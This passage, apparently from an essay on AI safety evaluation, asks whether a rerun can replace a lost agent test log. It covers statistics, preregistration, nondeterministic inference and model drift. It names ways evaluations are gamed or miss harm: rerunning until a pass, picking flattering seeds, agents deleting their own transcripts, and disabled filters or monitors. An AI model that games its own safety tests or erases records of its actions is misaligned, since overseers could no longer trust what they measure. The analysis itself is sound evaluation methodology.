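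Equivalence testing is stricter. The tester first sets a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and accepts the two results as equivalent only if the whole error bar for the difference (usually a 90% interval) lies inside that margin. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used a margin of 2 percentage points to compare models with and without various scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds lowered measured safety by 0.8 points on average. With more than 60,000 scored responses, this difference was statistically significant but still within the margin.

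The made-up developer has far too few attempts for this. If both runs had produced 12 harmful actions in 300 attempts, the interval for the difference would still be about 2.6 points either way. The old run can't be extended, so the rerun would need roughly 1,900 attempts to bring the interval inside 2 points, even with identical rates. At 300 attempts, "the rerun agreed with the original" usually means only that there was no sign of a large difference.

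### Running the test until it passes

Everything so far assumes that the developer reran the test once and reported whatever it found. Suppose instead that the developer may run the test up to five times and needs only one pass, which requires 300 attempts with no harmful action. An agent that does harm in 1% of attempts would pass a single run with probability 0.99^300, or 4.9%, but would pass at least one of five runs with probability 1 − (1 − 0.049)^5, or 22%. The transcripts of the passing run would be genuine, so reading them would not reveal any earlier failed runs. To keep the probability at 5% with five tries, each run would need 457 clean attempts.

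None of this requires bad faith. An agent that does harm only once in a thousand attempts fails the same rule 26% of the time. A developer that sincerely believes its agent is safe may put the failure down to bad luck, or to a glitch in the harness, and run the test again. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that AI experiments are especially prone to this, because another run costs seconds and pennies and often leaves no trace in the published work. (Drug regulators restrict repeat testing for much the same reason.)

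Losing logs can have the same effect even if nobody selects anything deliberately. Suppose that logs vanish after 50% of failed runs but only 5% of passed ones, perhaps because staff take less care of results they regard as spoiled. The developer replaces each lost run until a log survives. If π is the chance of passing a single run, the chance that the surviving log shows a pass is

0.95π / (0.95π + 0.5(1 − π)).

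For the agent with a 1% rate, π is 4.9%, and the surviving log shows a pass 8.9% of the time. The second figure depends on the ratio between the survival rates of passing and failing logs. If 90% of all logs were lost regardless of the result, it would be 4.9%, the same as π. If every failing log were lost, it would be 100%.

This pattern of loss makes a clean result weaker evidence that the agent is harmless. Such a result is 11 times as likely from a harmless agent as from one with a 1% rate, down from about 20 times without the loss. With up to five tries, the ratio falls to 4.5. A reader who doesn't know how many tries there were can't tell which ratio applies.

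### Data missing at random and not at random

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of loss depends on. Data are missing completely at random if that chance depends on neither the lost data nor anything still on record. For example, a disk failure might wipe out a random tenth of the transcripts. The remaining 270 attempts are then a fair sample, so the loss only makes the test smaller.

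The standard but confusing term "missing at random" means that the chance of loss depends only on data that survive. That is, P(lost | X, S) = P(lost | S), where X is the lost data and S is the surviving data. Suppose that long transcripts tend to overflow the disk, but the summary still lists the length of every attempt. The transcripts of all 200 short attempts survive, and none contain harmful actions. Only 50 of the 100 long transcripts survive, and two of them contain harmful actions. The rate among surviving transcripts is 2 in 250, or 0.8%. But the rate among the surviving long ones is 4%, and long attempts made up a third of the run, so the better estimate for the whole run is 1.3%.

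Data are missing not at random if the chance of loss depends on the lost data even after accounting for everything on record. Nobody can correct for this using only the surviving data. It could easily happen in the made-up example, because the harm includes deleting records. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may also delete its own transcript, or crash the machine before the harness saves anything. If half of all harmful attempts disappeared this way and the developer left them out of the results, an agent with a 1% rate of harmful attempts would show a clean record 22% of the time, as often as if it had five tries at the evaluation.

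Many evaluations drop incomplete attempts. Dubois and colleagues filtered out empty and incomplete runs, and they say the right treatment depends on the goals of the analysis. For a safety test, the incomplete attempts are the first ones to look at. If nobody can recover them, the developer can at least report the range of possible harm rates. If ten attempts are missing from a run of 300 and the rest show no harm, the rate of harm across all 300 is between 0 and 3.3%. That range is often too wide to be very useful, but calculating it doesn't require guessing why the attempts are missing.

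Whether a loss is at random can also depend on what the developer discloses. In the earlier example of the developer that loses half its failed logs, the data are missing not at random for a reader who sees only the surviving log. But if the developer keeps the count of harmful actions from every run and publishes all the counts, including those from runs whose logs are gone, the reader can add them up. The lost logs then no longer bias the total, provided the developer reports the counts honestly.

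### Fixing the rule before the rerun

Developers can prevent selection by deciding everything before the rerun starts, depositing the plan where they can't alter it, and reporting every run. Researchers call this preregistration. Gringras describes it as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", although reporting standards have begun to cover it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on tests of chemical and biological risk, has developers state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

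The plan for regenerating the lost log should state how many reruns the developer will make, on which scenarios, and with how many attempts. It should define a harmful action and list the faults that would void a run, in terms that don't depend on the result. Vaccaro likewise asks researchers to decide in advance how they will treat refused and malformed answers, to disclose what they have already tried, and to confirm that data collection has not begun.

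The developer also has to specify in the plan how it will combine the new run with the old summary. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* shows how much this choice can matter. Some of its prompts had been tested in more than one round, so the results table could use either the round with the larger time budget or the earliest round. Both rules were reasonable, but the choice between them changed the results for four of eight models and moved the headline figure by 7 percentage points.

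A fixed rule is only useful if a good model can pass it. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) set thresholds in advance for how consistently a language model had to rank the same answers when asked twice. The model's rank correlation was 0.40, when 0.90 was required, and they published the failure instead of relaxing the threshold. They also concluded that a pilot with about 2% of the calls would have shown that the model could not meet the thresholds. The made-up developer can check this with arithmetic. A rule that allows no harmful actions in 300 attempts fails an agent with a 0.1% rate of harmful actions about a quarter of the time, so the developer should either choose a rule that allows a few harmful actions in a longer run or accept the failures when they occur.

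Vaccaro argues that registration is still useful when experiments are cheap, because their low cost makes undisclosed searching easy. This is a reply to the view, which Vaccaro attributes to Horton and colleagues, that such cheap experiments make registration pointless. The reply seems right for reruns, where the whole problem is the number of tries.

A harder worry to answer is that a developer could rehearse in private and register the rerun only when it knows the outcome. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes fixing the procedure now and applying it to the first suitable model released afterwards, which nobody can have rehearsed on. A developer replacing a lost log can't do this, because it has to test the old model. But rehearsal doesn't raise the chance of passing if the setup stays the same and the registered run draws new random outputs.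 An agent with a 1% rate passes that run 4.9% of the time, however often the developer has rehearsed.

The developer could still cheat by trying many settings in private and registering the most flattering one, or by running the registered test several times and reporting only the best result. If the same seed (the number that fixes a pseudo-random generator's sequence) reliably produces the same outputs, the developer could also search for a seed that gives a favorable result. An outside evaluator can prevent all three by taking the settings from records made before the logs were lost, choosing the seed after registration, and running the test itself.

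## Whether the same log can be produced again exactly

A developer that still knows the seeds of the original run might not need statistics. If the same seeds, prompts and weights produced the same 300 transcripts, the developer would recover the lost log. Whether they do depends on how the computer uses a seed to choose tokens.

### From seed to token

To draw a token, the software takes a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random generator. It lays the tokens' probabilities end to end along a line of length 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains the number.

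Suppose the agent is about to write either "keep", with a probability of 90%, or "delete", with 10%. It writes "keep" if the random number generator produces a number below 0.9, so 0.8995 gives "keep". In a rerun, the same seed will produce 0.8995 again, but the seed doesn't affect the probabilities. If a rounding difference lowers the probability of "keep" to 89.9%, the same 0.8995 gives "delete". With two tokens, a shift of 0.1 percentage points changes the choice for one draw in a thousand.

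The draws themselves can also go wrong. If one generator serves many requests, an extra request can use up a number and push every later draw along by one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post about the open-source serving engine SGLang, describes a fix. Each request has its own seed, from which the engine computes a separate random number u_i for every token i. It then picks the token with the highest value of

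z_i/T + g_i, where g_i = −ln(−ln u_i).

Here z_i is the token's raw score and T is the temperature. This rule samples each token according to its probability, but other requests no longer affect the draw.

At temperature zero, the software picks the most probable token instead of sampling one at random. This is called greedy decoding, and a small shift in the probabilities changes the pick only when the top two tokens are nearly tied.

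### Why the probabilities move

A computer calculates each raw score through many additions and rounds after each one. If it could keep only three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 would come to 1,250. Because of this rounding, the order of addition can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) equals 0.1, but (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 equals 0 because adding 0.1 to a 21-digit number rounds the 0.1 away. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (September 2025), gives this example and another, in which adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

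The many cores of a GPU (the kind of processor that runs most language models) finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found that this is mostly not why outputs vary when a model generates text, although it is a common explanation. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

The batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, does vary. A GPU runs kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Suppose a kernel must add 100 numbers for each request. With a large batch, each core can take one request and add its numbers in sequence. With a small batch, that would leave most cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum into five groups of 20, add the groups on separate cores and combine the results. This changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding. Batch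 size depends on how busy the server is, which the user cannot see or control.

Batch invariance means that a request's output does not depend on the other requests processed with it. To achieve it, engineers have to make every kernel that sums numbers add them in a fixed order. This is hardest for attention, the operation that draws on information from earlier tokens. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 when four cores are free, and into a different number of pieces when more cores are free. A batch-invariant kernel always uses the same piece size, such as 256 tokens, which would give three pieces of 256 and a remainder of 232.

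These rounding differences can grow large enough to change the text a model produces. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same prompt, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word. Every later token depends on the words before it, so the two runs were continuing different texts from then on.

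### How often the outputs differ

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. There were 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the lab repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

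Batch-invariant kernels were slower than ordinary ones. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to about 34% in SGLang later that month.

Running a model on a different machine can change its output, just as running it in a different batch can. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero in 12 configurations: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They used BF16, a common 16-bit number format that rounds 1.00012 to 1. Across the configurations, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and about 1 point on MATH500, which has 500 problems. Individual answers changed a great deal on both tests,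 but over 500 problems the gains and losses mostly cancelled out. A safety test with 30 scenarios is closer in size to AIME'24, so its score may vary more, though repeated attempts at each scenario would steady the average somewhat.

With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation on AIME'24 fell to nearly zero for all four models. To save memory, the researchers built LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. Calculating in 32 bits makes the rounding errors much smaller, so they rarely change a token, but the order of addition still varies.

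### What engineers could repeat by late 2026

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tested LayerCast on seven matrix multiplications and three types of GPU. None of the seven gave identical results on all three types, because the chip maker's software picks the kernel that is predicted to be fastest on each GPU, and different kernels add in different orders. The researchers' own system, ReproFuse, chooses the order of addition from the dimensions of the matrices alone. With ReproFuse, each of the seven gave results identical to the last bit on all three types, and it ran between 1.17 and 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

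ReproFuse covers only the linear layers, which do most of a model's arithmetic. Attention and some smaller operations may still differ between GPUs. Cooper and colleagues also describe LLM-42, a 2026 system that works only within one type of GPU. It lets a server generate text in its usual fast way, regularly checks the tokens against a replay computed in a fixed order, and goes back to correct any mismatch.

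The best evidence that a long run can repeat exactly comes from *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026), which studied a different question. Xu and Chen tested small language models at temperature zero with vLLM, another open-source serving engine, in its batch-invariant mode. An automatic check stopped one run after 3,700 calls to the model. They started again from the beginning, and the new run reproduced all 3,700 calls token for token. When a cloud provider later moved their work to another card of the same type, they repeated 900 calls for each of three models, and these also matched.

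On a different type of card, about 58% of one model's calls produced different outputs at temperature zero, and about 67% did with seeded sampling. Both cards were from Nvidia and shared a chip architecture, and the software, settings and requests were the same. Xu and Chen recomputed nine of their main results for this model from the new outputs and reached the same conclusion each time, and no configuration's accuracy moved by more than about one percentage point. For a developer who had lost a log, such a rerun would support much the same claim about the model but would not recover most of the record.

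Ordinary setups reproduce logs less reliably. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), a study of how language models revise their answers, the researchers tried sending a Llama model four requests at a time instead of one, but gave up because the outputs failed to match in seven of eight cases. Their records were unusually thorough but still lacked the GPU driver versions and full checksums of the weights. Records should also include the serving engine. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) treats it as a setting in its own right and compares five engines on the same models.

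Rerunning a model on identical inputs can also produce different results. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) reports that a file-handling accident destroyed the results of 128 model calls after the researchers had finished their analysis. They registered a plan, checked that the inputs were identical byte for byte, and ran all 128 calls again for $1.19. Every registered verdict came out the same, but the limit they could place on the effect rose from 0.039 to 0.056, so a bound the paper had claimed no longer held. They published both sets of numbers. The second run was a fresh replication, and a developer that reports a tight limit from a lost run should expect a similar change.

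vLLM 0.30.0 can replay a recorded run, but it can't regenerate a lost log this way because the replay feature needs the recorded tokens as input. *MAServeBench* (2026) used the feature to test serving speed, and all 16,077 output tokens matched the recording.

### Agents and hosted models

In most of these experiments, a model answered fixed prompts. An agent's prompt grows as its tools return results, and a one-character change in a result can alter the probability of every later token.

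A change of date can alter a model's outputs, and it is easy to overlook. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt format for one Llama model inserts the current date. When a set of runs continued past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts seemed to give different outputs on different GPUs, but the change of date caused the differences. They disappeared once the researchers used the same date for every run.

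A tool's output can also include the time, for instance in a file listing that shows when each file was last changed. Process numbers and the names of temporary files vary from run to run. A command that finishes in 29 seconds on a quiet machine may hit a 30-second limit on a busy one, so the agent gets an error message where it previously got a result. Two tools running at once may return in a different order, and web pages may change between runs. In a test like τ-Bench, a second language model plays the customer, and its text has to repeat exactly too.

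Agents are also more exposed to the rounding problem. A server usually keeps its earlier calculations for a conversation and extends them at each turn. If it loses them, it has to process the whole conversation at once, which can change the order in which it adds numbers. Batching is a separate source of variation. LMSYS cut prompts of different lengths from the same long text and sent them in random batches. In 50 trials, one of these prompts produced 18 different outputs in the ordinary mode and only one in the deterministic mode.

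A tester can control much of this by restoring the same machine image, setting a false clock, cutting off the network and giving the tools stored replies. AISI's sealed-off Linux machines provide some of this control. But the stored replies would normally come from the log, so a developer that lost the log and saved nothing else has lost them too. If the agent reached the real internet in the original run, an exact repeat would also require sending the same requests to the same systems again. That may be harmful, and the systems probably wouldn't give the same replies.

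Someone who tests a model through a provider's service has far less control. The user writes the prompt and can usually set the temperature, but the provider chooses the GPUs, kernels and batches, and may have changed the model since the original test without renaming it. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues report in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) that in 2024 OpenAI offered a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", a label that helps users notice changes on the provider's side, but promised only "mostly consistent" outputs even with both. An outside evaluator can't regenerate a log without the provider's help, whereas the made-up developer can at least try because it runs its own model.

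### The odds of a perfect copy

Suppose the developer has done nearly everything right, and the chance that a rerun departs from the original at any given token is only 1 in 100,000. If a transcript has 20,000 tokens, the chance that all of it comes out the same is

(1 − 1/100,000)^20,000 ≈ 0.82.

If each transcript has an 82% chance of being reproduced exactly, the chance of reproducing all 300 is 0.82^300, or about 1 in 10^26. For a 95% chance of recovering the whole log, the chance of departing from the original at each token would have to be below about 1 in 120 million. Without batch-invariant kernels, it can be far higher. In the Feynman test, the most common answer made up 7.8% of all answers after 1,000 tokens, which would correspond to roughly one departure in 400 tokens if a departure were equally likely at every token.

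If a transcript also includes 200 tool calls, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning something different, the chance of a perfect copy falls from 82% to 67%. These calculations assume that departures are independent of one another. In practice, a setup often either repeats reliably, as Xu and Chen's did on one type of card, or consistently fails to, so the developer should look for a systematic cause before attributing a mismatch to chance.

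If the developer knows only that each transcript has an 82% chance of being reproduced exactly, they can expect about 246 of the 300 to be exact copies and 54 to differ, but they can't tell from the text which are which. A transcript that differs still matches the original up to the first changed token, and the rest is a new sample of what the agent might have done.

Given the original outputs, an exact copy would be the same whether the agent's rate of harm is 0.1% or 10%, so it can't help anyone tell those rates apart. The 300 old attempts and 300 regenerated ones would together contain between 300 and 354 distinct attempts, and the developer must not count them as 600. If the developer wants more evidence about the model, it should use new seeds. Rerunning the old seeds can recover the record, which matters more than another sample in a case like that of the switched-off monitor.

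### Recognising an exact copy

A developer can easily check whether its setup is repeatable by running the test twice and comparing the results. If the two runs differ, at least one of them doesn't match the original log. Even if they agree, the current setup may differ from the old one. When Xu and Chen repeated their calls on the same type of card, the outputs matched, but most were different on the other type. The developer can check the new text against the old only if something survives from the original run.

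Ideally, the developer gave an outsider a checksum of each transcript before the logs were lost. If a regenerated transcript has the same checksum, it can be treated as identical to the original. A different checksum is much less informative, because a single changed date would produce one even if the agent behaved identically.

Fragments of the old text may survive in a report, an email or an alert from a monitoring system. How much a matching fragment proves depends heavily on where in the log it appeared. All 1,000 Feynman answers began with the same 102 tokens, so a matching opening would have proved almost nothing. A distinctive sentence from near the end is much better evidence, because a run that had diverged earlier would be unlikely to produce the same words.

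Token counts often survive in billing records or log headers. Yuan and colleagues found that the length of a reasoning model's answer to the same question typically varied by thousands of tokens between BF16 configurations. If lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2,000, two unrelated transcripts will have the same length about once in 7,000 times. One match between an original and a regenerated transcript is therefore fairly strong evidence that they are the same, and 300 matches would be overwhelming. Short answers vary much less in length, so a match is weaker evidence, and replacing one token with another doesn't change the count.

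Token counts can also show whether the prompts were the same. In earlier work, Xu and Chen's software sent the model the correct answer along with every question. Repeating the tests did not expose the fault, because each repeat contained it too. They found it when they compared the server's count of prompt tokens with the count for the prompt they had meant to send.

Matching scores for each attempt are evidence that a rerun reproduced the old log only if those scores would normally vary between runs. Suppose the old summary lists harm in 12 particular attempts, and the rerun shows harm in the same 12. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of harm, a fresh replication would match that pattern about once in 10^22 times. If the harm instead came from a scenario that triggers it every time, any rerun would repeat the pattern.

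When part of the log has survived, the developer can regenerate that part too and compare the two versions. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), a study of how AI models read diagrams, used a version of this check to look for drift. Some calls had returned no response, so the researchers ran them again several days later. They also repeated a random selection of successful calls, chosen without looking at the old results, and compared the answers and prompt token counts. The same method can test for exact copies. If 30 of the 300 transcripts survive and all 30 regenerated versions match the originals exactly, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of the others differ from their originals. That holds only if the surviving transcripts are a fair sample. If only short transcripts survived, the check would provide little evidence about the long ones.

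Without any such trace, the developer can report that it reran the test with the settings it believes it used before, but it has no basis for calling the result the original log.

### Whether repeatable tests hide risk

Joshi and colleagues think that pursuing identical outputs is a mistake. They argue that a language model defines a range of possible outputs with different probabilities, and that a test that reduces this range to one answer per prompt hides most of what the model might do. Dangerous outputs may be rare enough to appear only when testers sample many times and vary the prompts. Joshi and colleagues prefer "distributional reproducibility", meaning that repeated runs produce each kind of output at about the same rate, and "semantic stability", meaning that the substance of an answer stays the same even when the wording changes.

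For greedy decoding, the argument is correct. Suppose that at one decisive step the agent has a 60% chance of acting safely and a 40% chance of doing harm. At temperature zero it always acts safely, so ten attempts show no harm. At temperature 1, ten attempts would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.6^10) of showing the harm at least once. If the percentages were reversed, greedy decoding would show harm every time and exaggerate the danger. Batch-invariant kernels also make all ten greedy attempts identical, provided the tools behave the same way. The developer's 300 attempts would then count as only 30, and the upper limit after a clean run would be 9.5% instead of 1.0%.

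But outputs can be repeated without greedy decoding. SGLang's separate seeds work at any temperature, so the developer can give its 300 attempts 300 different seeds. The attempts will then vary as much as ordinary samples do, and anyone with the same setup can repeat each one. Joshi and colleagues define exact repeatability in a way that rules out sampling, which makes the conflict look greater than it is. They also accept that exact repeatability is valuable for debugging and some scientific audits, and that it lets testers reliably reproduce a dangerous output they have found. Their argument is a good reason to reject a safety claim based on one greedy run per scenario, but not a reason to avoid recording seeds or fixing the order of addition.

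This reply answers only part of the worry. Xu and Chen note that the batch-invariant server's outputs differ from the standard server's, so a developer that tests in one mode and serves customers in the other is testing a slightly different system. The effect on average behavior is probably small. Xu and Chen found that accuracy changed by up to one percentage point between cards, which would be harmless in most benchmarks but is as large as the limit that 300 attempts without harm are meant to establish. A developer that claims harm is very rare should therefore run at least part of the test in the mode its customers will use.

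Making runs repeatable also reduces the number of attempts that fit in the same computing time. If each attempt takes 34% longer, the time needed for 300 ordinary attempts is enough for only about 223, and the upper limit after a clean run rises from 1.0% to 1.3%. Keeping a second copy of the files on another disk is a better way to protect against a lost log, since it would cost almost nothing and wouldn't depend on GPUs, clocks or tools. The better reason to make runs repeatable is that an outsider with access to the weights could rerun a surviving transcript and confirm that the model produced it.

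## Whether the rerun tests the same model in the same setup

Rounding differences don't change the model's weights, and their effects mostly cancel out over many attempts. A rerun months later can differ from the original in larger ways, because the developer may load a newer snapshot, update the harness or send the transcripts to a different grader. The result may still be 0 harmful actions in 300 attempts, but the rerun would have tested a different agent or counted harm differently.

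### What can change between two runs

| What differs in the rerun | What the new result describes |
|---|---|
| Weights | another model, even if it has the same name |
| Numerical precision | a slightly altered copy of the model |
| System prompt | the same weights under other instructions |
| Filters | a different combination of model and safeguards |
| Harness or tools | an agent with different opportunities to do harm |
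| Task set | the same agent in other situations |
| Grader | the same behavior, counted by another standard |

To save memory, a provider may quantize a model, which means storing each weight at lower precision, such as 4 bits instead of 16. This shifts every weight slightly. A few hundred attempts are too few to tell whether quantization doubled the rate of a rare harm, so a developer that claims a rate below 1% should rerun the test at the original precision.

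The system prompt can change while the weights stay the same, and a checksum of the weights would not reveal the change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates put altered system prompts into Grok, the chatbot on X.

Filters are separate programs that block dangerous requests or outputs. Suppose an agent attempts harm in 2% of trials and a filter stops nine of every ten attempts. A run of 300 trials then has a 55% chance of showing no harm with the filter on, but only about a 0.2% chance with it off. A developer that tested without the filter and reran with it could get a clean result that provides very little evidence about the model alone. The developer may not know whether the filter was on, as happened when Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were switched off.

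A rerun with tighter time or token limits will tend to make an agent look safer, because an agent that is cut off does no further harm. Limits can also make a working model appear to fail. An earlier version of the study behind *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* had called models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu, inaccessible. The researcher later found that his own software timed out after 60 seconds and logged any slower answer as a connection failure. He also tested 11 current models under two output limits, and eight failed under the tight limit but gave valid answers under the generous one. He withdrew the claim, although he couldn't prove that the timeout had caused the original failures, because the provider had since retired the models.

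A developer may also repair faulty scenarios before the rerun. If it rewrites five of the 30, it can compare the two runs only on the other 25, and only if the old summary gives counts by scenario. Results from the rewritten scenarios can't show whether the agent was harmless in the old ones, even if the rewritten ones are better.

A changed grader can hide a change in the agent. If the agent does harm in a fraction p of attempts, and the grader catches a fraction s of the harmful attempts and wrongly flags a fraction f of the harmless ones, the reported rate is

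ps + (1 − p)f.

Suppose the old grader caught 90% of harmful attempts, the new one catches 45%, and neither raises false alarms. If the agent's true rate of harmful attempts doubled from 4% to 8%, the reported rate would be 3.6% both times. A clean run is also weaker evidence with the new grader. After 300 attempts with none flagged, the upper limit on the rate of harm is 1.0% if the grader catches everything and 2.2% if it catches 45%. If the old grader still exists, the developer can run both graders on the new transcripts, and any difference between their verdicts is then due to the graders.

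### One name, several models

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early demonstration that a model can change while its name stays the same. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One test asked the models whether each of 1,000 numbers, half of which were prime, was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

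The stored answers explain much of the drop in GPT-4's score. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. In March the model's answers averaged 638 characters, but in June they averaged about four, because the model skipped the steps and gave only a verdict. The June version also called nearly every number composite, which is right half the time on such a test. Its lower score therefore reflects how it followed instructions more than how well it did arithmetic, and nobody could have learned that from the two scores alone.

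GPT-4 also became less likely to answer sensitive questions. A tester who lost a March safety log and reran the test on "GPT-4" in June might have got a better result, but from a different model. Such drift could easily favor the developer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes that providers may modify a model in response to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safeguards. A rerun after such a fix might miss behavior that the original run would have caught, because the provider has since corrected it.

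Providers now typically offer version-pinned endpoints, which are addresses where users can expect to reach the same version of a model each time. Pinning keeps users from confusing a March version with a June one. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that the provider may still change its software, its hardware or the model itself.

Bugs can also change a model's answers without anyone intending it. According to Chauvin and colleagues, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before the company noticed, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes one bug that stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens, so some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. A rerun during those weeks could have misrepresented the model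 even if it used the right weights.

Anyone who reaches a model through a reseller may also be getting a different model from the one advertised. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared answers from resellers' endpoints with the characteristic outputs of known models. One reseller charged the official price for GPT-5, but its endpoint's answers matched GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model.

### A score that barely moved

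*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* shows that a model's outputs can get much worse with little change in its score. The study repeated an evaluation on 421 Python exercises with three versions of a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct: the base model, one trained with rewards for code that passed tests, and one trained with rewards for code that a larger language model approved. The first run saved 32 answers to each exercise from each version. The second generated 128, using the released weights on different hardware.

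A larger model from the same family judged every answer by reading it, without running the code. The score is the percentage of exercises for which the judge would approve at least one of 32 answers. An answer is invalid if it contains no code or code that Python can't parse.

| Version of the model | Invalid answers, first run | Invalid answers, second run | Judge's score, first run | Judge's score, second run |
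|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.39% | 0.40% | 95.96% | 96.10% |
| Rewarded for passing tests | 0.42% | 63.04% | 95.72% | 92.70% |
| Rewarded for a judge's approval | 0.42% | 66.90% | 96.67% | 93.95% |

Two thirds of the last model's answers could not run, yet its score fell by less than three points. Almost all of the invalid answers had an extra closing bracket or one of the wrong type, as in "for i in range(1, len(numbers))):". The score fell so little partly because the judge approved 61% of these invalid answers, and partly because an exercise counts as solved if the judge approves at least one of its 32 answers. Even if the judge approved only 10% of answers to an exercise, the chance of at least one approval would be 1 − 0.9^32, or about 97%.

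Other measures showed the damage. When the researcher executed the code from the second run, the base model had at least one working answer in 128 for 44% of exercises, and the judge-rewarded model did for 28%. On the same measure, the judge scored them at 97% and 96%. A smaller judge was more sensitive to the damage, and its score for the judge-rewarded model fell from 96% to 80% between the runs.

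The researcher could not find the cause. The weights might have been corrupt, or the software might have loaded them wrongly or wrapped the prompts in a different chat template. The length limit is an unlikely cause, because answers cut off there would have had missing brackets, and only one of the 36,051 invalid answers did. The base model's steady results are evidence against a fault that affected every model. But the software fetched the base model from a public library and the two trained models from local folders, so a fault in loading from those folders would not have affected the base model. A developer that reruns an unaffected model as a control should load it the same way as the model under test.

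The larger judge also scored the two runs separately, so a change in its behavior may have contributed to the small drop. The researcher could have checked this by using the current setup to rejudge the first run's answers, which had survived.

Those surviving answers are also the only evidence that the models once wrote valid code. Without them, the comparison for the judge-rewarded model would have been 96.67% against 93.95%. The approximate 95% interval for that change, −5.4 to −0.1 points, barely excludes zero, so many developers would have reported a successful replication.

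The same fault would be even harder to notice in the hypothetical developer's agent, because an agent whose commands mostly fail to parse rarely deletes anything. The rerun could easily show zero deletions, matching the old summary.

Scores can also match when most of the individual results differ. Zeng and colleagues kept a small model fixed and changed only how the software read its answers to 104 yes-or-no questions about charts. One method compared the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no", and the other labeled the two answers A and B and compared the model's scores for those letters. Switching methods turned 40 wrong answers into right ones and 39 right answers into wrong ones. The total rose by only one question, although 79 of the 104 results changed. Guessing at random both times would be expected to change about half.

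A developer should therefore compare more than the headline count. Old summaries and log headers may still show how often the agent refused, how many tokens it used and how many attempts ended in an error. If those figures differ a lot in the rerun, the matching counts of zero deserve little confidence.

### When the model is gone

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* ranked eight open models, all served by a single commercial provider, using measurements made from 30 May to 11 June 2026. When the researcher tried the endpoints again on 17 August, four of the eight were unavailable because the provider had withdrawn them on 15 July. Ten of the 15 models named in the study were no longer available.

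The study survived because the researcher had saved 293 raw outputs, which still let him check much of the analysis. He writes that with only summaries, half the paper "would be unfalsifiable". Someone might still find the open models' weights elsewhere, but that would not fully solve the problem. The researcher queried the models by name and could not establish which weights had answered, so nobody can show that a downloaded copy matches them.

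Retiring a model ends access to it but doesn't necessarily destroy the weights. A developer can keep a snapshot of its own model for as long as anyone relies on the safety result. Storing it costs little, since a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The developer also needs to keep the chat template and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because the same weights may behave differently without them. An outside evaluator of a closed model depends on the provider to keep the snapshot available.

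If the weights are lost, the developer might train the model again from the same data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared small models that had learned from the same data and received the same safety training. Models that went through pretraining (the long first stage of training) in separate runs failed on noticeably different prompts. Reusing the original random seed on other hardware hardly reduced the difference. But when two models shared one pretrained base and differed only in the random order of examples in the later training, they failed on nearly the same prompts.

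A retrained model is therefore a poor substitute for a lost one, especially when the claim concerns particular scenarios. It might have a similar overall rate of harm, since the training data strongly influenced how often the models in the study failed, but the developer would have to test that as a new claim about a new model. Retraining gives a better substitute if the pretrained base survives and only the later training has to be repeated. The models studied were small, so the results may not carry over exactly to the largest ones.

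### Checking which model is running

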